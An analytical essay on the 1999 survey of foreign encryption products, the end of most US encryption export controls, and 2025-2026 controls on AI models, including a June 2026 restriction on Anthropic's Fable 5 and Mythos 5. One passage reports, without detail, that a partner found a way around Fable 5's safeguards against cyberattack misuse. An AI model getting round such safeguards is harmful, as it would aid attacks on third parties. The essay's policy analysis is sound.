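# The 1999 George Washington University survey of foreign encryption products and the debate over controls on open-weight AI models

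## What the 1999 survey counted and how

In June 1999 five researchers from George Washington University and NAI Labs, the research division of the security company Network Associates, published *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey of encryption products from outside the United States. They listed 805 products from 35 countries. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and at the time US companies often needed a government licence to sell the stronger kinds abroad. The researchers wanted to know how much comparable encryption foreign buyers could get without going to a US company. On a later project page, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the university calls the work one of the first of its kind and "arguably" a cause of changes in the US rules.

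People have since revived the argument in the debate over open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own hardware. They reason that if foreign developers release capable open-weight models, controls that only US developers have to obey will hurt those developers without stopping anyone.

In the debates over both encryption and open-weight AI models, the question is whether a US export control achieves anything when people abroad make the same thing. An export control requires a government licence before an item, software or technology may go abroad or to a foreign national. Critics of a control argue that it is ineffective because of foreign availability, meaning that a comparable item is available from sources outside the controlling country. This criticism is strongest against a unilateral control, which one country imposes while other producing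 countries impose nothing equivalent.

In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Wolfe (1998) argued that export controls on encryption were futile because strong encryption was easy to get abroad. Wolfe cited a 1982 expert panel which had concluded that export controls work only if the United States is the sole source of a technology, or if the other possible sources are friendly countries with controls as secure as its own.

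The significance of this depends on what the controls were for. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in the National Research Council's study of cryptography policy, identifies two purposes based on conversations with senior officials. One was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, since intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some of their ability to read foreign communications in the long run. The other was to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. A control can serve either purpose for a while even if some foreign products exist, so the number of products alone could not show whether the controls were working.

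### The encryption rules in early 1999

The rules depended mainly on key length, the number of bits in an encryption key. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, reported that in January 1997 a Berkeley student found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 computers, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour. Searching all the 56-bit keys at that speed would take about 82 years. Special hardware was much faster. Wolfe recounts that in July 1998 a custom machine costing $210,000 found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It broke the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government standard since 1977 and the most common cipher in commercial products.

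For most of the 1990s, US companies could freely export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for that limit and supposed that it came from a political compromise. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they filed a plan to develop key recovery, a design that lets an authorised third party obtain the key. According to the Commerce Department's policy account, *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, new regulations at the end of 1998 removed the requirement to file a plan.

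In early 1999 a company could export 56-bit mass-market software after a one-time government review. Stronger products generally needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries were a large exception, which the Commerce Department estimated covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70 percent of its financial institutions. The rules were also looser for foreign subsidiaries of US companies, health and insurance companies, online merchants, and products with key recovery. They were stricter for source code. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, a guide for open-source developers, concluded that in practice nobody could legally export encryption source code electronically, although anyone could export the same code in a printed book.

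The Commerce Department ordinarily had to consider foreign availability when deciding on licences for goods on its list, whereas the State Department could ignore it. The 1996 transfer to Commerce might therefore have given software companies a legal argument. Clinton's order prevented this by suspending the foreign-availability provisions for encryption, on the grounds that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to. After that, a list of foreign products could help persuade officials or Congress, but it did not oblige anyone to grant a licence.

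### The database and the three-week update

Hoffman and colleagues built on a database of encryption products that Trusted Information Systems, a Maryland security company, had kept since 1993 with Hoffman's help. The company's president, Walker (1994), told a Senate subcommittee that a trade group, the Software Publishers Association, had commissioned the work. At the time, the administration claimed that export controls did no economic harm because foreign companies sold no encryption products. A list of a few dozen confirmed products would refute that claim, and by May 1994 Walker had 340.

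By early 1999 the government had stopped claiming that there were no foreign encryption products to list. The Commerce Department cited the database's last full count, from December 1997, of 656 foreign products and 963 US ones. It disputed the conclusions drawn from that count, arguing that foreign countries had controls too, that US companies dominated the market and that US encryption was better. An updated list could only be much weaker evidence against these arguments than the first list had been against the earlier claim.

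The update took three weeks. The researchers posted a call for information, with a deadline of May 18, to newsgroups and mailing lists on cryptography, privacy, firewalls and internet standards. They also sent it to people who might know of foreign products and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, but most of the new entries came from web searches. For each product, the database recorded the manufacturer and country, the platforms it ran on, what it encrypted, which ciphers it used and how the maker distributed it.

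The researchers concentrated on finding new foreign products and spent less time on the old entries. They reported 149 new products, exactly the difference between the old total and the new total of 805, so they seem to have removed none of the old entries. Some entries were up to six years old, and security companies merge and drop products, so some of the 805 may no longer have been on sale.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobbying group, paid for part of the research. NAI Labs was the former research arm of Trusted Information Systems, whose president had testified against the controls. These ties give little reason to doubt the count, since the Commerce Department was willing to use the previous one. They matter more for the accompanying judgments, especially on quality, because readers had little besides the researchers' word to go on.

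### The results

The United Kingdom had the most products, 139, followed by Germany with 104 and then Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. Six countries were new to the list: Estonia, Iceland, the Isle of Man, Romania, South Korea and Turkey. Hoffman and colleagues also counted 512 foreign companies, including distributors as well as manufacturers, in at least 67 countries. Most of the new products were software, and most protected communications, such as email and private company networks, rather than stored data.

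At least 167 products, about 21 percent of the total, used what the researchers called strong encryption, meaning at least one of five ciphers that support keys longer than the 56 bits of DES. Triple DES appeared in 123 products, IDEA in 54, Blowfish in 36, CAST-128 in 12 and RC5 in 2. These counts add up to 227 because one product can offer several ciphers.

For the policy question, 167 is a more useful number than 805. US companies could already export 56-bit products after a review, so they could compete with foreign DES products. The controls mattered where foreign companies offered more than 56 bits and US companies could not.

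Even the figure of 167 is only a rough measure of that group, because the researchers sorted products by cipher rather than by the key length in use. Blowfish accepts keys as short as 32 bits, so a Blowfish product could in principle be weaker than a 40-bit export browser, though many of the listed products appeared to use the full 448 bits. The definition also left out some ciphers with long keys, such as the 128-bit RC4 sold by several of the companies that Hoffman and colleagues profiled, and Mitsubishi's own 128-bit cipher, MISTY. The true number was probably higher than 167, which is consistent with the researchers' wording of "at least".

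The count rose by 149 products in 17 months, or about 23 percent. Hoffman and colleagues described these products as new to the market, but some were new only to the database. Mexico went from one product to six because of what the researchers called the "discovery" of five products from a single company, Seguridata Privada, founded in 1996. The survey form asked when each product first became available, but answering was optional, and the results do not separate products launched since December 1997 from older ones that the earlier searches had missed. The researchers expected to find many more with more time, so 805 is probably low as an estimate of what existed, and part of any increase between two counts comes from better searching.

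The researchers did not recount US products in 1999, though they thought that number had probably risen too. The earlier counts give some idea of what a comparison might have shown.

| Date of count | Foreign products | Foreign countries | US products | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1994 | 340 | 22 | 423 | Walker |
| December 1996 | 570 | 28 | 823 | Denning |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 | Hoffman and colleagues |
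| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | no recount | Hoffman and colleagues |

Between May 1994 and December 1997, the foreign list grew by 93 percent and the US list by 128 percent, so the foreign share of the database fell from about 45 percent to 41 percent. The drop may only reflect where people looked. Still, these numbers don't readily support the conclusion that export controls were moving the industry abroad. A count of foreign products alone could not have shown a shift in either direction.

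### Whether the foreign products were any good

Hoffman and colleagues wrote that foreign and US products were on average of "comparable" quality. Critics of the controls relied on a claim like this because the Commerce Department maintained that American encryption was superior on the whole. The researchers supported the claim in two paragraphs, reporting that NAI Labs had bought or downloaded a number of foreign products over the years, had found good and bad products from both the US and abroad, and judged the two groups about equal. They described no tests, criteria or scores.

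Trusted Information Systems had made almost the same judgment in 1996, and the National Research Council's committee examined the basis for it. The company had brochures for all of the 800-odd products then on its list, including US ones, but copies of fewer than 10 percent of them. Two years earlier, Walker had described ordering DES programs from six foreign suppliers. He said that, on a "limited examination", the programs implemented the cipher soundly but took some shortcuts. For instance, many built the key from a phrase the user typed, whereas a product for government secrets would have generated a random key.

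That shortcut can greatly weaken security. The National Research Council's committee read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found several that managed keys badly. A Danish product used DES with a key of eight typed characters. If the user types only lower-case letters, there are 26 to the eighth power possible keys, about 209 billion, which is fewer than a 38-bit key provides. That user would get less protection from the advertised 56-bit cipher than a 40-bit US export product could give. An Israeli product came with a "super-password" from the vendor, and the manual for a British one recommended a single master key for a whole organisation. The committee considered this a minimum estimate of the weaknesses, since vendors don't advertise defects in their brochures.

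The survey found no reason to think that US stand-alone security products were superior on average, and it mentioned a reviewer with no training in cryptography who got into the "protected" files of four out of eight popular US programs in under two hours. "Comparable" may well have been right, in the sense that much commercial encryption, both US and foreign, was poor.

The government had done its own testing. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, released a joint study. Banisar (1996) reprinted the press release and unclassified summary in *EPIC*, a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The NSA acquired 28 products from 22 foreign producers in 10 countries, partly through the Trusted Information Systems database. Of these, 21 claimed to use DES and 7 used proprietary ciphers. The agency found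 some less secure than advertised, but censors removed the technical findings, so the public version did not show how many or how much less secure. Wolfe complained, with some justification, that this made the official view hard to rebut, and outsiders could not check either side's claims about quality.

The joint study found that customers could not measure a product's real strength, so they sometimes chose a foreign product with "DES" on the label over a US one that looked weaker. US companies could therefore lose sales even to weak foreign products. Those products did little harm to the NSA, however, because it could presumably still read the traffic. The existence of many foreign products with strong labels is therefore decent evidence that the controls were reducing US companies' sales, but weaker evidence that the controls had stopped helping intelligence agencies.

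### How foreign sellers used the US rules

Hoffman and colleagues found that foreign companies were using the controls as a sales argument. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, promised long keys and no back doors, told customers that there were no "political" limits on key length, and said that Estonian law let it export to almost any country. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, promoted WebSecure by pointing out that export versions of US browsers had only 40-bit encryption. The German company Brokat offered to "top up" the same browsers to 128 bits. SSH Communications Security in Finland listed freedom from US export restrictions among six reasons to buy its software. Data Fellows, also Finnish, still advertised that its products escaped the US munitions regulations, but this was out of date because those regulations had not covered commercial encryption since 1996.

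The researchers looked for such statements and presented them as examples, so the statements don't show how common the practice was. They show what sellers thought would persuade customers, but not whether it did. One report in the survey comes closer to a buyer's decision. In January 1999 India's defence research organisation told the Central Vigilance Commission, another government body, that US export products were too weak to rely on, and the commission replied that it might require Indian financial institutions to buy security software from Indian companies.

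### Products, sales and use

A list of products gives every entry the same weight, however widely it is used. The single Mexican product in the 1997 database was freeware, while Check Point, an Israeli company, had more than 77,000 installations of its network security products worldwide in April 1999. The survey form included a question about units sold, which was also optional, and Hoffman and colleagues published no total. Denning had noted that the number of copies in use was unknown in the earlier data too.

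The available figures show that encryption was little used. Denning reported that in December 1996, when the database already held 570 foreign products and 823 US ones, only 10 percent of some 650,000 public websites offered encrypted connections. The National Research Council's committee thought that US controls were part of the reason. US companies sold most of the world's general-purpose software, and people are much more likely to use encryption built into a browser or word processor than to install a separate program. Very few foreign companies sold such integrated products, and the 1996 joint study found that every general-purpose program with encryption was American. Controls could therefore have kept most foreign traffic readable even though many foreign stand-alone products existed. The committee thought general indifference to security was probably also to blame, because encryption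 was little used inside the United States as well, where no controls applied.

In an appendix to the survey, Hoffman and colleagues reprinted a September 1998 report by a committee of outside advisers to the Commerce Department, who wrote that simply counting foreign products "is not an accurate measure of the impact of controls". The advisers criticized the controls and called the damage to US industry "palpable". As evidence, they described the history of one company, Brokat, which had barely existed four years earlier. It got into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could obtain in US browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software and was moving into other kinds of electronic commerce, and encryption made up at most 10 percent of its revenue.

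Unlike the 805 database entries, a case like this connects a specific US restriction to specific lost business. Such cases were hard to collect. For the 1996 study, the Commerce Department sent questionnaires to 206 software vendors and other interested parties and got 36 completed surveys from makers of encryption software. Only one of those makers could give specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale after the US government had denied a licence. This is weak evidence that the controls did little harm, since many companies said they never applied for licences, and a customer who expects a refusal may never contact a US vendor. As a result, both sides in 1999 had a good count of what foreigners could buy but knew very little about what they were using.

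## The Senate hearing and the end of most encryption export controls

Lance Hoffman, who led the survey, released it on 10 June 1999, the day he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. It was considering the PROTECT Act, a bill by its chairman, John McCain, to loosen controls on encryption exports. The New York Times had run a story on the survey that morning. According to the hearing transcript, published as *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts read from the story in his opening statement. He cited the 805 products and repeated the newspaper's description of 167 of them as using ciphers too strong for even the most powerful computers to crack. He did not read its remark that the survey offered no evidence of how much people abroad used encryption. He left for another hearing well before Hoffman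 testified.

Kerry announced a "change of mind". He said he had been cautious because he hoped the government could slow the spread of encryption and shape demand abroad, but he now doubted that "we alone can control the development of this marketplace". Hoffman may have given Kerry new figures to support this position, but the survey cannot have caused his support for the bill. McCain introduced the PROTECT Act on 14 April 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, and Kerry told the committee that he was an original co-sponsor. The survey's call for information was still open almost five weeks later.

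### The bill and Executive Order 13026

The PROTECT Act would have made foreign availability a legal ground for export. For products with keys longer than 64 bits, a board of government and private-sector members would have judged whether a comparable foreign product was on the market or would be within twelve months. The Secretary of Commerce would have had 30 days to accept or reject the board's finding, the courts could have reviewed that decision, and the President could have overridden it. The bill would also have allowed exports of products with keys of up to 64 bits after a short review, and exports of stronger products to many companies and friendly governments. It would have lifted export controls on products using the Advanced Encryption Standard, the planned successor to DES, by January 2002 at the latest.

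Hoffman's database would have been natural evidence for such a board. James Robinson, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, objected that a foreign product could count under the bill even if it had different uses, cost too much to compete, was hard to use or had few users. His criticism was fair and applies equally to the survey.

Supporters of the bill wanted a new law partly because President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 of November 1996 had suspended the existing foreign-availability test for encryption. The order also ruled out court review, because Clinton determined that the government could not put the facts about foreign availability before the public or a court without revealing classified information. The *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that issued export licences, reprints this passage.

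In a 1996 case over the export of a diskette of encryption source code, the plaintiff, Karn, argued that the ciphers on it were already widely available in other countries. A federal district court in Washington called this a foreign policy dispute and declined to rule on it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The order is only part of the reason the evidence went to Congress. Walker had already testified to a House subcommittee in October 1993 and to a Senate subcommittee in May 1994, when the State Department still controlled encryption exports and could ignore foreign availability.

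### The government's replies

Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the NSA, told the committee that foreign products were often less widely used than reported, and less secure and harder to use than their makers claimed. She gave no figures and offered the senators a classified briefing on matters she could not discuss in open session.

Her main argument, which did not depend on those claims, was that the NSA was concerned about "ubiquitous" encryption, not about one terrorist with strong encryption. Many of the world's communications were still unencrypted, she said, and the government could find an individual solution to an individual problem. On this view, a foreign product does little harm to intelligence until large numbers of people use it, and one cannot tell when that happens by counting products.

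William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, conceded that 128-bit encryption was available. He would not argue much over whether it was "widely" available, since it soon would be, but he said that its use lagged well behind its availability. If foreign availability were the only criterion, he said, the United States would have no controls on machine tools, biotoxins, ingredients for chemical weapons or semiconductor manufacturing technology, because it now had a monopoly on very few technologies. He found it ironic that Congress had spent a year telling him that foreign availability should not be decisive for satellites and computers, and might now decide that it should be for encryption.

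In response, Senator John Ashcroft of Missouri got Reinsch to agree that a terrorist group could buy encryption from Siemens in Germany, bring it into the United States and exchange secret messages with the Middle East without breaking any US law. Ashcroft complained that officials kept citing terrorists to defend a policy that kept American companies from competing but did not stop terrorists. He thought encryption would probably become ubiquitous anyway, and that the world would use foreign software if US firms could not sell theirs.

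Ashcroft was right about determined users, but both officials had already conceded this. His prediction about foreign software is a better reply to McNamara, because if it were true, the controls would only delay ubiquitous encryption, and foreign firms would take the market in the meantime. The senators would have needed data on market share and use to test that prediction, and the survey did not have it.

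Jim Bidzos gave the best answer to Reinsch. He was vice chair of Security Dynamics, which owned RSA Data Security, whose encryption was built into the Netscape and Microsoft browsers. He testified for Americans for Computer Privacy, the lobbying group that had helped pay for the survey. Bidzos said that building supercomputers or biotech laboratories took expensive equipment and rare skills, whereas writing encryption software took a high-school textbook and a personal computer. He guessed that about 100 million people could do it. That was surely an exaggeration, but David Aucsmith of Intel made the same point more carefully when he said that designing a good cipher is extremely difficult but implementing somebody else's design is relatively easy. This is a good reason to think foreign availability is a stronger objection to controls on software than to controls on machine tools.

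Bidzos also provided some evidence for McNamara's side. He said some Americans were still using the weak export versions of browsers, mainly because they did not know it and had not upgraded. Many foreigners presumably did the same, since they had to find another company's product to get strong encryption, while Americans could upgrade freely. This would change once banks and shops required stronger encryption. Bidzos said that was already happening in the United States, where Wells Fargo, Fidelity and E-trade required 128-bit browsers.

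Bill Frist, the only senator who questioned Hoffman, asked him whether the controls had held back the development of encryption abroad. Hoffman called them "marginally effective" and said the market had a greater effect than US legislation. That morning's New York Times had gone further, counting the survey among the growing evidence that the controls had "largely failed".

### What the new rules freed and what they kept

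On 16 September 1999, fourteen weeks after the hearing, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length without a licence once the government had done a technical review. They could sell to individuals, firms and other non-government customers in every country except seven that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. They could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments. Companies, privacy groups and internet advocates criticised the draft rules, and the Commerce Department widened the definition of retail and the provisions on source code before issuing the final version on 14 January 2000.

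The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a system in which a company submitted its product for review and could ship it to non-government customers 30 days later. To count as retail, a product had to be generally available to the public and easy to install, with encryption that the customer could not easily modify. High-end routers and switches did not qualify. Mass-market products with encryption of up to 64 bits no longer needed a review.

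Companies still needed a licence to sell strong non-retail products to foreign governments, and officials still decided case by case whether to allow exports of commercial source code, toolkits and technology. Companies also had to file reports after many exports of products above 64 bits.

Licence applications for encryption fell 37 percent, from 1,749 in fiscal 1999 to 1,094 in fiscal 2000, even though the new rules covered only about eight and a half months of the second year. The government had refused only 20 applications in fiscal 1999, under the old rules, so the burden on companies must have come mostly from delay, paperwork and sales they never tried to make.

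Between January and September 2000, companies submitted 1,077 items with strong encryption for review. McNamara had told the senators that export reviews gave the NSA valuable insight into what companies were selling, to whom and for what purpose. In 1996, officials had told the National Research Council that the controls had two purposes, to delay strong encryption and to monitor it. The January rules largely gave up on the delay but kept much of the monitoring.

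In October 2000 the Commerce Department went further and let companies export most encryption to any customer in the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had notified the government.

### Why the policy changed

The administration had planned a review for September 1999 before anyone had seen the survey. McNamara told the committee that officials had promised the review a year earlier, when they last relaxed the rules, and that they would look at what other governments were doing. The administration had already loosened the controls in 1996, 1997 and 1998. The survey could therefore have influenced how far the September 1999 decision went, but not when it came.

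Pressure from Congress was heavy, but it had also built up before the survey came out. The main House bill, the SAFE Act by Representative Bob Goodlatte of Virginia, would have allowed exports of generally available encryption after a single 15-day review. It had 204 co-sponsors when Goodlatte introduced it in February 1999, 257 by the day of the hearing and 258 in the end, so a majority of the House had signed on before the survey's release. In the previous Congress, McCain had sponsored a bill that the administration generally favoured, but by April 1999 he was sponsoring one that it opposed.

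Neither bill was sure to become law. The House armed services and intelligence committees approved much more restrictive versions of the SAFE Act, and 258 votes would have been 32 short of overriding a veto in a full House. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the PROTECT Act on 23 June, but neither bill went any further. Still, officials had good reason to write their own terms, since Congress might otherwise have set them. Their September policy was closer to the SAFE Act than to the PROTECT Act, under which many customers might have had to wait until 2002 for 128-bit products.

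A court case probably mattered most for source code. Daniel Bernstein, a professor who had written an encryption program, argued that the licensing rules violated his right to free speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It also found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to block publication. The rules set no firm deadlines, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. As Hecker explains, the Commerce Department generally exempted publicly available software from its export rules, but not encryption software.

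The ruling threatened the other encryption rules too, because the judges declined to separate the source code provisions from them. But the ruling might not have survived. District courts in Washington and Ohio had rejected similar challenges, and the appeals court withdrew its opinion on 30 September 1999 to rehear the case, two weeks after the administration announced its new policy. In January 2000 it sent the case back to the original judges to reconsider under the new rules, and the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein the following month that he could post his code online. The case plausibly explains the looser treatment of source code, but it would not by itself have required the government to lift controls on finished commercial products.

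Industry lobbying and the growth of electronic commerce are harder to separate. The exemptions the administration had granted by the end of 1998 went largely to industries that needed strong encryption to do business online. The remaining rules suited mass-market software badly. Bidzos and Aucsmith pointed out that a company selling millions of copies through shops and computer makers could not report who every customer was, since buyers registered only if they chose to. The Bureau of Export Administration says an "intensive dialogue" with industry since March 1998 helped shape the policy. Officials had an interest in presenting the change as cooperation, but the exemptions do follow companies' complaints.

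The administration's evidence that the US control was not unilateral was the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 33 states to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Until December 1998, its members could let companies export mass-market encryption software of any key length. They then agreed to control such products above 64 bits. Reinsch wrote that "export control policies without a multilateral approach have little chance of success". But each government still decided which exports to approve, and if other members approved most of them, the US control was unilateral in practice. Bidzos noted that the agreement carried no penalties and that Israel and South Africa, which both exported strong encryption, were not members. On 2 June 1999 the German government declared that companies could make and sell any encryption product within Germany, and it promised to simplify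 its export reviews.

Before the survey appeared, it was not obvious that most of the controls would be lifted. *Where the United States Goes the World Will Follow—Won't It?*, a 1999 comment in the Houston Journal of International Law, urged the industry to stop demanding an end to regulation and to seek a compromise with the administration. It also reported law professor Michael Froomkin's argument that US dominance of the software market had stifled foreign competitors, so foreign governments had less need for bans of their own. If that is right, US policy depended on US market share, and officials had reason to worry about foreign competitors even when those competitors were small.

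Foreign competition was a cause of the change, but the administration would probably have relaxed the controls in September 1999 without the survey. Reinsch did not cite Hoffman's numbers when he conceded that 128-bit encryption was available. The Bureau of Export Administration explained the new policy as a response to "international marketplace developments" and did not mention the survey. In its 2000 report, the Bureau still maintained that only a "small" number of countries could produce highly sophisticated encryption, so the survey had not changed the official position on that point. The change was already under way, and the survey gave its supporters a current number to quote. The evidence supports little more than George Washington University's own claim that the work "arguably" led to changes in the rules.

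### The 2016 survey

In 2016 Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. By then the dispute was over whether to require companies to build in back doors that let investigators read encrypted data. They listed 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546, or 63 percent, came from outside the United States, with Germany the largest foreign source. The foreign total was lower than in 1999, but this does not show a decline, because the earlier database had been accumulating entries for six years. Unlike the survey by Hoffman's team, the 2016 survey also counted US products, so it could give a current foreign share.

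The George Washington University researchers saw no reason to think that foreign products were generally better or worse than American ones, since cryptography is an international academic field and products everywhere use the same published ciphers. That is a good reason to expect similar designs, but it is little evidence of how well each company implemented them.

The paper concluded that anyone who wanted to avoid a US back door could easily switch to a foreign product. Ashcroft had made the same argument with his example of the terrorist and Siemens, and McNamara's reply still has some force. A back-door law would miss the people who switched, but it would still reach the much larger number who use whatever encryption comes with their phone.

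## Controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026 and the foreign alternatives

Critics now also cite foreign availability as an objection to AI controls, but the objection works against only some of the measures that "export controls on AI" can mean. The government can restrict who gets access to a US closed model, which users reach over a network while the developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights. It can stop US developers from publishing weights openly. It can restrict Americans' use of foreign open-weight models. Or it can control the chips needed to train models, as it has done since October 2022.

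Just Security's 2025 essay *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would ban both exporting AI models to China and importing them from China, including open-source models.

| Measure | Example | What would have to exist abroad for the objection to work |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting a US closed model | The January 2025 rule and the June 2026 letter | A comparable model that the restricted users can get |
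| Restricting publication of US open weights | The export half of Hawley's bill | A comparable model that the restricted users can get |
| Restricting use of foreign open weights in the United States | The import half of Hawley's bill | Nothing, because the foreign model is the target |
| Restricting chips | The rules since October 2022 | Comparable chips |

The foreign-availability argument therefore applies directly to controls on US models, whether closed or open. It is not an argument against restricting foreign models within the United States, since such restrictions make sense only if foreign models exist. A good foreign model weakens the case for chip controls only if its developer trained it without the controlled chips.

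### The January 2025 rule and its exemption for published weights

The Biden administration tried to control closed models in January 2025, a week before it left office. The Commerce Department's export office, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The Bureau would normally have refused, but companies based in 18 favoured places, such as Japan and Germany, could mostly have received the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered closed weights that foreign developers trained on chips made with US technology. It added no restrictions on remote access, so foreign customers could keep using the most advanced US models over the internet.

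The Bureau concentrated on weights because anyone who steals a copy can keep using the model, remove its safeguards more easily and pass the copy on. One aim, as with the encryption controls, was to delay the spread of weights so that the Bureau had time to understand each generation of models and develop protections.

The rule exempted every model whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, as measured by widely used benchmarks. The threshold for controlling closed models would therefore have risen whenever anyone in any country published a more capable model.

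The rule therefore included a kind of foreign-availability test, which was in one way better than the 1999 survey. It depended on the quality of the best alternative rather than the number of alternatives, so a single very strong open-weight model could have exempted most closed ones. But the test relied on general benchmarks, so the rule would also have exempted a closed model that was ordinary overall but unusually good at, for instance, finding software flaws.

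The Bureau gave several reasons for not controlling published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits outweighed the risks "for now". Small companies could use open weights to build products such as translation tools, and independent researchers could study safety and work on defences against cyberattacks. All of these reasons could stop applying, and the Bureau said the government would keep monitoring the risks. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, stated more categorically that the rule would not inhibit publication "in any way". Just Security's essay adds a political reason, the backlash against a California AI safety bill that had included open models.

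For closed models, the Bureau set the threshold at 10^26 partly because weaker models were already available from foreign sources, so controls on them "would be ineffective". It expected foreign developers to keep producing increasingly powerful models behind the frontier (the most capable models at any given time). Unlike the Clinton administration with encryption, the government accepted the foreign-availability argument for models behind the frontier and defended controls only on frontier models.

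In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the rule, the Bureau, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind it, told its staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. As of December 2026, the Bureau does not appear to have issued a replacement covering model weights.

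### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two AI models, a kind of access the January 2025 rule had deliberately left open. It sent the US developer Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for a specified export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the two were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available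 to a more limited group.

The letter arrived on the afternoon of 12 June, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The department based its legal authority on its power over emerging technologies and on the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that risk to justify requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world.

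Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. The department had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring such access under export controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on all use of it. Weights fit export law best, but controlling them would not have affected ordinary users, since Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

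The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past the safeguards. He said the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

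Anthropic also argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. This argument relied on the availability of alternatives, but GPT-5.5 was American, not foreign. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order would have achieved little even without foreign alternatives.

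On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said these were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to the Bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to Fortune (2026), he said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic. The stated reason was therefore a change in the security risk. Officials may also have worried about foreign competitors, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the US AI industry, as Rozenshtein pointed out. But the withdrawal is not good evidence that foreign models had made the control unworkable.

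### GLM-5.2 and Sakana Fugu

On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released its GLM-5.2 model to subscribers of its coding service. It published the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, advertises an MIT licence with "no regional limits, technical access without borders". The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

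Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, called this release a response to the US order and wrote that it was no coincidence. The order could have influenced the timing and marketing, but not the model itself, because a model with 753 billion parameters can't be trained in a day. Even the timing may have been luck, since companies normally plan such launches well in advance and the model card does not mention export controls. Z.ai did take advantage of the moment. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models".

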